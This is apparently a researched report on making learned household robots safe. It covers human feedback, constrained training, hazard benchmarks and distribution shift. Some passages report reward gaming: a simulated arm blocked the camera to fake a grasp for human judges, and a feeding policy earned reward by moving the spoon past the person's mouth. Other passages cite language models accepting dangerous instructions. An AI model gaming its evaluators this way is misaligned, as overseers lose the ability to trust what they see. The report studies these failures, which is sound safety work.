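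With RECAP, each task needed its own specialist version of the model. Physical Intelligence released a successor in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this one general model matches the specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, after training on the experience they had collected. The training data include clumsy attempts, with notes on their quality and speed so that the model can learn from them without imitating them by default.

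The newer model can also learn from spoken coaching. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task its developers had collected no demonstrations for, it made a few false starts and did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several coaching sessions, the developers trained a higher-level policy to generate those instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. Spoken coaching would be far easier for a household than steering an arm, but it would also let people teach tasks that the maker had never tested.

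### Does learning stop before sale?

In the systems that Physical Intelligence describes, the policy generally does not change while the robot is working. Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model and repeat. They start each retraining from the original general model because this helps prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. But data can keep coming from customers after the robot is sold, so learning continues in steps, and each new version is a different policy from the one that earlier tests covered.

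The steps may become shorter and more numerous. Amin and colleagues name real-time updating as a direction for future work, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data. In October 2026 the company opened a service that lets customers upload their own data, retrain its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. The original developer may never have tested the retrained policy on the customer's robot or for the customer's task.

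Collecting data from customers is part of the business plan for home robots. The American company 1X takes orders for a humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO can do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. For anything harder, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee operates NEO from California, seeing and hearing through its sensors. 1X's chief executive describes the first deliveries as an experiment in which customers help the robots learn. Owners can opt out of some of the data collection.

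### What remote operators contribute

Remote operators do the parts of the job that the robot's policy can't and step in when it fails, and both kinds of work produce training data. The balance among these roles varies a lot between companies.

*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes accounts by two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra says these interventions continuously generate data for the next version of the model. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, found that including its own data in the model's early training halved interventions per load.

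House cleaning still depends much more on people. Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. Its chief executive told CBS News that the robots first learn to imitate people and then train to exceed them. He said they cannot yet climb stairs or decide where to vacuum without direction, which comes mostly from humans, and he expected to phase out the company's technicians around 2028 or 2029 (relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*). In December 2026, a person was still operating each robot from a central location with help from AI, according to Maxam (2026) in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*.

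An operator who steps in at the right moment may well prevent an injury, so a year without accidents in these homes would be evidence about the policy and the operator together. To learn how safe the policy is on its own, an assessor would need to know how often the operators took over and what would probably have happened if they had not.

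## Can human feedback teach a robot to be safe?

Human feedback can make a robot break safety rules less often if someone can state the rules and the training includes the dangers. Feedback works poorly for dangers that the people giving it never saw, or that the robot's software cannot tell apart from harmless situations. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and the trials with physical robots took place in laboratories.

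### What feedback leaves out

People reward a robot for what they can see it do. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated arm to grasp an object. The arm learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The owner of the table-clearing robot compares clips on her phone and could make the same mistake. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the carving knife, she may well prefer a clip in which the blade passes close to the child's shoulder.

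A reward model can be wrong even when every human judgement it learns from is correct, because it may reward something that merely accompanies success. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and the software failed to distinguish running to the right from getting the coin.

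Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for the same problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they wrote a "true" reward function and had a program use it to choose the better attempt in each pair. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these choices, tested it on new pairs and used it to train a policy.

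| Simulated task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Task success after practice with the learned reward | Task success after practice with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back therefore usually brought it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward moving it further back. During practice, the robot learned to score higher by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward model gave this policy an average score of 277, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person.

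The reward model was accurate on the test pairs because they came from the same kind of attempts as the training pairs. Practice then led the robot to movements that were in neither set, and the reward model scored them wrongly. A reward model's 98% agreement with people is therefore very little evidence that the robot will behave safely. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the choices, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

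The researchers collected all the comparisons before the robot practised. This made the test harsher than common practice, because many developers collect new comparisons after each round. A person who saw a clip of the spoon behind the head would vote against it, and the next reward model would probably be better. Tien and colleagues also suggest collecting new comparisons, though they explored this only briefly.

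Sometimes the reward model lacks the information it needs. In a separate version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the food's position from the reward model's inputs, so the model could not learn that the food mattered. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The task was still possible, since a policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without the food's position.

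Physical corrections have the same weakness. If the older person pushes the arm away because the soup it is carrying is hot, and the robot has no feature for heat, the push will still change the weight of some other feature. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot estimate how well its features explain a push and learn little from one that they explain badly. This avoids a wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn about hot soup. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and colleagues let people teach the robot the missing feature.

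Rare dangers hardly appear in the data. If a child reaches for the knife at one dinner in 500, there is a 90% chance that 50 recorded dinners will not include it. Developers could stage such moments, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, point out that steering a robot through unsafe behaviour to record it is expensive and can be unsafe. Trial and error is no easier. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that ratings of physical attempts are expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has very different consequences for a robot than for a program that writes text.

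Finally, members of a household may want different things. Suppose the owner always prefers the faster of two clips, the older person always prefers the slower one, and the owner supplies 70 of every 100 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores the fast clips about 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A robot that maximises this score will be fast every time, not 70% of the time, so the older person, who has more to fear from a fast robot, gets no benefit from his 30 comparisons.

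### When the scene changes

A reward that worked in training may not work for new objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches a person keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person does this because liquids damage electronics, but the robot may learn only to avoid laptops. It would then carry a glass of water over a phone and take an unnecessary detour to keep a dry sponge away from a laptop. Even a robot that has learned the right lesson for the training objects may give arbitrary scores to new ones.

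GIFT tries to repair this with a language model and without retraining the reward:

1. The language model receives descriptions of the movements the person preferred and of other movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It writes down the intention that best explains the difference, for example "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".
2. In a new scene, the language model decides which objects matter for that intention. It matches each of these to a training object that played the same role, so a phone might stand in for the laptop. It marks all other objects as irrelevant.
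3. The old reward function scores each possible movement as though it involved the matched training objects.

The score of a new path *ξ*′ is *R*(*f*(*ξ*′)), where *R* is the unchanged reward and *f* replaces each new object with its match.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks: placing a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects in total and kept the training and test objects separate. They measured how often the reward picked the one of two paths that a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the other two. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their names, or by asking a language model without telling it the intention. Matching by name, for instance, confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush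 when the robot was packing art supplies.

The researchers also used a physical arm in two of the tasks. GIFT's reward correctly treated modelling clay as an art supply and an iPhone as a valuable, although the robot had not trained with either object.

This is a promising way to carry a lesson to new objects, but most of the tests involved sorting belongings, where a mistake hurts nobody. The language model may also state the intention too broadly or too narrowly. If it summarized the owner's detour with the carving knife as "keep cutlery away from people", the robot might refuse to bring a spoon. If it wrote "keep the carving knife away from the child", the robot might hand her the scissors. GIFT has no way to hold back when it is uncertain, and the experiments supplied correct labels for every object, which a camera in a dim kitchen may not provide. It also needs at least one demonstration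 that reflects the relevant danger.

### Training with a limit on harm

So far, safety has been one of many things that people's approval might include. Developers can instead separate it from the task. They define a cost *c*, for example 1 each time the robot breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and look for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise *J*_R(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *b*

Here *J*_R(π) is policy π's average total reward per attempt, *J*_C(π) is its average total cost, and *b* is the limit. Later moments usually count slightly less in both totals. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process.

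Training software cannot easily search only among policies that respect the limit, so it turns the limit into a price. It maximises

*J*_R(π) − *λ* (*J*_C(π) − *b*)

where *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of practice the software adjusts the price:

*λ*_new = *λ*_old + *α* (*J*_C(π) − *b*), but never below zero

The penalty for harm rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls once the robot is below it. The constant *α* sets the size of the adjustment.

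Suppose the table-clearing robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it moves a knife within half a metre of the child, and the limit is 0.1 per dinner. A hurried policy earns a reward of 10 at an average cost of 0.6, and a careful policy earns 8 at a cost of 0.05. With *λ* = 1, the hurried policy is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the careful one 8 + 0.05 = 8.05, so training favours the hurried policy. But its cost is 0.5 over the limit, so with *α* = 0.5, *λ* rises by 0.25 each round. After eleven rounds *λ* passes about 3.6, and the careful policy becomes worth more. Real policies change gradually instead of switching all at once, and training tends to settle with the cost near the limit.

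A designer could also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the right size is hard to choose. In this example, the robot would still hurry with any penalty below about 3.6, and a much larger penalty might teach it to avoid the table.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the constrained method to a vision-language-action model. They began with a model that had learned from demonstrations in simulation, and let it practise in simulated homes drawn from a set of 150,000. It had to find an object, pick one up, or find one and then pick it up. The software charged a cost for five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

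- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in tight corners
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging or displacing fragile things near the target
- making a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is switched on

They compared the result with FLaRe, a method in which the robot practises for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. Each cell shows the success rate and the average cost per attempt:

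| Task | Task success only | Fixed penalty | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the limit cut the cost by 84% compared with training for task success alone, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. It also behaved better when it failed. When Zhang and colleagues set practically impossible tasks, their model had an average cost of 2.2, while the model trained only for success kept bumping into things and averaged 71.7.

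These are large improvements, but an average of eight violations per attempt in the hardest task is far from safe. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had reached, rather than basing it on how much harm would be acceptable. A relative limit is a sensible way to compare methods in a laboratory, but a company selling robots to families would have to justify an absolute one.

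The robot also learned mainly from the dangers that the designers had built into the scenes. When Zhang and colleagues used the same training in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. They reported that the robot also avoided five kinds of unsafe behaviour that were not used in training, with a combined cost of 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original five rules already caught at least 95% of the violations in each new category. Collisions with walls, for example, were new only because they had not previously had their own category. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the robot would handle really different dangers.

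None of the five rules concerns a person. Every violation counts the same, so a toppled egg counts as much as a toppled knife. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and say that real use would require weighting violations by severity. They also ran the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot for one picking task, and report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They show videos but give no success rate or number of violations.

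Weighting the costs would not fix a deeper problem, which is that the formula limits only the average. Suppose passing a knife close to the child costs 1, a deep cut costs 100, and the limit is again 0.1 per dinner. One robot passes too close at every tenth dinner but never does anything worse. Another makes no mistakes except that it deeply cuts the child once in a thousand dinners. Both average 0.1 per dinner, so both satisfy the limit. If every violation cost 1, the robot that cuts the child would average 0.001 and look a hundred times safer than the other. If the cut never happened during training, the software would not include it in the average at all.

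In their own simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues found that extreme cases became rarer. None of the attempts they analysed had a total cost above 10, and the highest total was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's highest. However, a high total usually means many violations, such as bumping into the same door repeatedly, and doesn't measure how badly a single event would hurt someone.

Newer methods change what the robot learns about harm. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a region from which it can stay safe. The policy learns to do its task inside that region and to move back when it nears the edge. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average, with a success rate 0.13 above SafeVLA's. Another AI model produces the safety scores for training by applying a written list of criteria to the images, so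 the robot may inherit that model's blind spots. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the danger of trial and error by having the policy practise inside a learned video model that predicts the results of the robot's movements, including collisions.

A policy trained with any of these methods may still output a dangerous movement. *VLSA* (2025) objects that SafeVLA treats safety as a penalty during training, and that nothing enforces a hard boundary once the robot is running. It proposes a filter that works after training, which a later section covers.

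### Testing for semantic hazards

A cost function requires a program that can recognise the harm, and semantic hazards are hard to write as rules that a program can check. Many researchers hope that large language and vision models can recognise these hazards, because they contain a great deal of everyday knowledge about things like knives and children.

One early test of language models as robot controllers was discouraging. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B using only text, with no physical robot. They gave the models sentences such as "My trust in this person is...", inserted descriptions like "a blind person" or "an older adult", and calculated how likely each model was to choose each answer. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a factory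 task. When choosing someone to cook dinner, it always picked a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B chose a sad face for the robot to show to old people.

Azeem and colleagues also found that models accepted dangerous and unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. Some users will deliberately ask robots to cause harm, so makers have to plan for misuse as well as mistakes.

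Those models are now old, and we can infer little about current ones from their specific answers. The bias could still matter for physical safety, because a robot that gives less weight to what a disabled person says might be slower to obey when she tells it to stop.

Google DeepMind built a much larger test, the ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It consists of questions about text and still images. For the image questions, they used an image generator to add a danger, such as a small child beside the robot, to ordinary photographs of homes and offices. This avoids staging dangerous scenes and produces rare ones in bulk. A second model then wrote instructions for each scene, and the model under test had to classify each instruction as undesirable or not. Other questions came from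 hospital reports of real injuries. The training data contain more than 2.9 million instructions, and the test set has 2,273.

Sermanet and colleagues also used these scenes to write rules for robots. A model proposed rules to prevent each undesirable outcome, and software assembled them into a "constitution", a plain-language list that the robot's AI model reads before it decides what to do. A further step searched for cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule. For one constitution, this raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, higher than with no constitution or with human-written rules.

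Written rules have an advantage over a reward model because a parent or an inspector can read them and add new ones, such as "never move the saucer with the tablets". Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend a single set of rules for everyone, since laws and customs differ. But even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people on about one question in six. Some of the questions are deliberately hard, and people also disagree with each other about what is desirable, so the researchers decided the labels by vote. The error rate therefore does not predict how often accidents will happen, but it is still too high for a household to rely on rules alone to keep knives away from a child.

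The newest benchmarks add video and sequences of events, but they mostly test what a model recognises or predicts. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) contains 13,200 clips made by turning ordinary robot recordings into dangerous scenes. They cover direct harm to a person and indirect harm from fire, electricity, water or falling objects. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether a model can choose the right response, explain the risk and propose a suitable next action. A decision counts as fully correct only if all the applicable parts are right. The paper reports safety deficiencies across sixteen models.

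A model that can describe a danger may still cause it when controlling a robot. Chen and colleagues tested this first in simulation and then on a physical arm. They built pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement, but one task is safe and the other is dangerous. In one simulated pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. The pairs solve an old problem in safety testing, where a clumsy robot can look safe because it fails at everything. A robot that completes the safe task has the skill for the dangerous one, so failing to refuse it shows poor judgement.

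Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on safe demonstrations only, 100 for each of ten tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at unsafe ones, although their training included no unsafe instructions. By the end of training, π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, completed 36% of the safe tasks in simulation and 33% of the unsafe ones. It reached a point where harm was imminent in 61% of the unsafe attempts, so in many of the cases that looked safe, the robot had tried to do the unsafe task and failed.

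The physical trials used π0 on a Franka arm, with 100 attempts per instruction. A soft mannequin took the place of the baby, and the researchers used harmless substitutes for the other dangers. They then retrained the model with an equal number of refusal examples, in which the arm approaches the objects and returns to its resting position before it does any harm. The figures show how often the robot completed each task:

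| Task on the physical arm | Safe version, safe examples only | Unsafe version, safe examples only | Safe version, with refusals | Unsafe version, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
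| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The robot trained only on safe examples handed over the dangerous object almost as often as the safe one. Ordinary demonstrations had taught it how to hand things over but not when to stop. This is close to the example of the knife and the child, and it happened on real hardware with a model trained in a standard way.

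The refusal examples made the robot much better at avoiding hazards and left it almost as useful. Software generated them automatically, so nobody had to steer a robot into danger. This is the strongest evidence so far that training can teach a robot to avoid semantic hazards. But it covers only five tasks in a small, carefully arranged workspace, and the software built the refusals from the same kinds of scenario that the tests used. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in scenarios where the safe and unsafe versions looked most alike, including handing things to a baby.

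Chen and colleagues suspect that the robot had partly learned to recognise surface patterns instead of the danger itself. A separate vision-language model, shown similar scenes, spotted 93% of the dangers to people, and the researchers think that training on movements may stop a robot from using information already available in such models. This is still a hypothesis, because the model that spotted the dangers was not the one inside the robot. If it is right, a robot that has learned not to hand a child a carving knife might still hand her a corkscrew if no refusal example had included one.

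## Why does a trained robot behave unpredictably in new surroundings?

A robot can have learned the right goal and still fail to carry it out. Suppose training has taught the table-clearing robot to keep glasses away from the child. It may still knock a glass off the table because the family's new lamp makes the glass look different in its camera images. Training shapes a policy's movements in situations like those in its data. In a very different situation, the policy still outputs a movement, but nobody has tested what that movement will be.

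### Where the differences come from

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot trained on and those it meets in use. It often comes from a change in the setting, such as when somebody moves the table, dims the lights, buys transparent plates or bumps the robot's camera so that it points a few degrees lower.

The robot's own small errors also cause shift, because they create situations that demonstrators rarely show. A gripper that stops two centimetres short of a cup may tip it, and the recordings contain no leaning cups. This can happen even in the kitchen where the owner recorded the demonstrations, under the same lighting.

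People change their behaviour once a robot is around. A child who stayed in her chair during the recordings may, a month later, hand the robot plates or block its arm for fun. An older person may start to lean on its base when he stands up. The maker could not have recorded these habits before the robot arrived, because they are reactions to it.

A software update can cause shift even when nothing in the room changes. The new policy moves the robot differently, so the robot gets into different situations, and the family's sense of where the arm will go is out of date. An update that helps on average can also make some things worse. *Body and Soul* (2026) compared a robot model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with the same model combined with a second AI model, Astra, in simulated kitchens. On multi-step tasks of familiar kinds, success rose from about 55% to 70%. But in 11% of the paired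 trials only the original version succeeded, so the combined version failed in one in five of the trials where the original had succeeded. Some of this is probably chance, since Xiaomi's model often failed at tasks that it had completed in other trials. Either way, a maker cannot assume that an updated robot can still do a task that the old version passed.

Better copying would not remove all of these differences. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that a robot that imitated its demonstrator perfectly would still face outside disturbances, such as a wet floor, and errors in its engineers' model of the machine.

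### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a robot learns by copying a demonstrator, the cost of its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. In their argument, *T* is the number of steps in the task, and *ε* is the robot's error rate, which is how often it picks a different movement from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator visited, averaged over all the steps. Each step has a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as a step can be).

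1. Until the robot makes its first mistake, it is in situations that the demonstrator also visited, so the training data cover them.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a particular step is therefore no greater than the policy's error rate at that step.
3. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere the data do not cover. In the worst case it does everything wrong until the end, which adds a cost of at most *T*.
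4. The error rates of all the steps add up to *Tε*. Multiplying this by the worst-case cost of *T* gives an extra cost of at most *T*²*ε*.

Suppose clearing one plate takes 200 steps, or 40 seconds at five movements a second, and the error rate is 0.001. The limit is then an average of 200² × 0.001 = 40 completely bad steps per plate. The robot would reach this limit only if all its errors fell in the first step, where it would have a 20% chance of going wrong and never recovering. If the errors were spread evenly over the task, the limit would be about 20.

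Ross and colleagues showed how to get a limit that grows only in proportion to *T*. The policy has to reach the low error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which is why DAgger collects the expert's corrections. Let *u* be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

We can compare the robot with the demonstrator by imagining a series of runs in which the robot gradually takes over the task. In the first run, the robot makes one movement and the demonstrator makes the other 199. The robot makes one more movement in each later run until it does the whole task. Each handover adds one decision by the robot, which is wrong with an average probability of *ε*, and a wrong decision adds a loss of at most *u*. After *T* handovers, the extra loss is at most *uTε* on average.

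For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this limit is 0.2 × *u*. If the robot nudges a fork and the demonstrator could straighten it with only one bad step, *u* is 1 and the limit is 0.2, compared with 40 for plain copying. If the robot smashes a glass, no demonstrator can undo it, so *u* could be close to 200 and the limit close to 40 again. Training on the robot's own mistakes therefore gives the weakest guarantee for irreversible damage, which includes most of the injuries that matter.

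The comparison between 40 and 0.2 also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because it assumes an error rate of 0.001 for both methods. That rate is harder to reach in the messy situations a robot creates than in the orderly ones a person demonstrates.

Both figures are upper limits. Most robots with a limit of 40 would probably do far better, because small errors often have little effect in real tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an artificial problem, in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence, where errors do build up in this way. With our numbers, their formula gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps. The limits also assume that the room is as it was in training, so they cover the robot's own errors but not the effects of a change such as a new lamp.

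### Does the theory still hold?

More recent work suggests that some of this growth is avoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can also keep growth proportional to the length of the task if certain conditions hold. Training has to use a penalty based on the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's movement, with the largest penalties for confident mistakes. The demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the policy must be the same at every step and able to represent what the demonstrator does. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's performance, adjusted for task length, did not get worse on longer tasks. The demonstrators in these tests were trained programs, which are more consistent than a tired person. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections from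 a live expert may still help in practice.

A robot arm's movement is a set of continuous numbers, so a copy of it is almost always off by a fraction of a millimetre, and counting mismatches is not a useful way to measure its error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even for a machine on which the effect of a small nudge fades by itself. For example, if an error of a tenth of a millimetre grew by 5% at every step, it would be about 1.7 metres after 200 steps.

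This result applies to simple policies, which output one smoothly varying movement for each situation. Many current models avoid the problem, at least in the cases Simchowitz and colleagues studied, because they choose among several plausible movements or output a short sequence of movements at once. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. However, sequences are riskier near people if the robot carries them out without looking again. At five movements a second, eight movements take 1.6 seconds, long enough for a child to put her hand in the way. The risk is much smaller at fifty a second, when they take 0.16 seconds.

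Gahlawat and colleagues try to limit the effect of shift with two layers of control. During training, a method called TaSIL penalises errors that the robot's dynamics would amplify. During use, a fast low-level controller corrects for disturbances and for errors in the engineers' model, without further training. Together they give a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the robot's possible states stay within a calculated distance of the intended ones. The guarantee is called "distributionally robust" because it covers a range of conditions near the expected ones.

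This helps when an arm carries a heavier dish than expected. However, Gahlawat and colleagues tested it only in numerical experiments, and the guarantee requires engineers to know part of the machine's dynamics. The guarantee covers the robot's physical state, so if the cameras mistake a child's sleeve for a napkin, the controller will still move the gripper accurately to the sleeve.

### What happens when testers change the scene

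For years, developers of vision-language-action models have reported results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with barely visible changes in where objects start. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. The table gives success rates for two of them: π0 from Physical Intelligence, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the freely available OpenVLA.

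| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Position, angle or field of view of the main camera | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Colours and materials of the room and table | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra objects, or the target object moved | 77.1% | 70.4% |

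The robots coped fairly well with new wallpaper but badly with a different starting pose, which a person would hardly notice. A wrist camera helped a lot because its close-up view changes little when the main camera moves. When Fei and colleagues combined two changes, success fell further than the separate effects would suggest. A maker who tests a dim room and a tilted camera separately will therefore probably overestimate how well the robot will perform when both occur together.

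Rewording instructions had little effect, seemingly because the model was largely ignoring them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. When the researchers changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. A household robot with this fault might keep reaching for the knife after someone tells it to take the spoon.

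Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LIBERO-PRO* that the robot models they tested had largely memorised movements. They changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, and models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test fell to 0% on some versions, especially when objects had moved. Robots reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and carried out the usual movement when the instruction was "xxx". One robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do both. The strongest model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

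Models from 2026 do better on these tests. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training on altered scenes succeeded in 69.6% of the full LIBERO-Plus test. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% on the same terms for a newer model that scores 96.8% on the standard tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, and 96.2% when only the arm's starting pose changes, which suggests that developers can largely fix this weakness.

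Moving the camera still causes many failures. The model in *ΔWAM* succeeded only 60.9% of the time when the camera moved, and its best rival about 76%. Averages can hide much worse results. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks fourth of fourteen overall but succeeds in only 9.8% of the tests with a changed camera, so its average would be of little use to a family that knocks the robot's camera.

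Tests with a wider range of tasks show larger gaps. *X2Real* (2026) found that all four models it tested did worse in unfamiliar simulated conditions, and one model's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no general-purpose model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task without task-specific training. Models with very different designs also tended to fail in the same ways. If this holds in real homes, using a second model to check the first would help a maker less than expected.

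### Physical robots in unfamiliar rooms

The clearest test in real homes comes from Physical Intelligence. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. The company then tested its robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, with ten trials per task in each home. The company reports consistent success on a variety of tasks, but three homes are a small sample, and the tasks closely resembled those in the training data.

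A further experiment in the same work separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations but gave each version the same number of distinct examples. They then tested these versions in mock homes that none of them had seen. Performance generally improved as the number of locations grew, and the version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

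Xiaomi reports a similar trend with far more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes trials in which robots had to store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The robots had trained on these tasks, but the rooms and the particular objects were new. The researchers varied how many hours of recordings, made by people with handheld grippers, the model learned from first:

| First-stage training | Success in new rooms |
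|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |
| About 20,000 hours, with a model twice the size | 79% |

The increase from 26% to 75% is large and was measured on physical robots. But the last doubling of the data, from about 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only 6 percentage points, and even the largest model in this comparison failed about one time in five. The company also ran these tests itself.

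Independent trials with physical robots have mostly been small. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested OpenVLA on an industrial arm without retraining it for the laboratory. The arm moved smoothly but made nearly the same motion whatever the scene. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in boxes with controlled lighting. One, ACT, succeeded in 9 of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 3 of 40 under unfamiliar ones, too few successes to measure the drop precisely. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) used a table-cleaning task with objects the robots had never seen. A model with better preliminary training scored 86.6% and one without it scored 73.3%, but each had only ten trials.

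### Has more varied training closed the gap?

More varied training has narrowed the gap for the kinds of change that the data contain. The trials by Physical Intelligence and Xiaomi support this, as does a retraining experiment by Fei and colleagues. They trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, and its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

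After the same retraining, the success rate with a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so more data of one kind evidently doesn't fix every weakness. In the π0.5 experiments, performance also improved more slowly with unfamiliar types of object than with new examples of familiar types.

New combinations of familiar skills are hard too. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model set a record with an overall success rate of 57.4%. It succeeded in 80.2% of single-step tasks, 57.1% of multi-step tasks it had trained on and 32.1% of multi-step tasks it hadn't. Progress is fast, since the previous best score on untrained multi-step tasks was 14.9%, but a robot that fails about two-thirds of the time is not ready to attempt new tasks in a kitchen.

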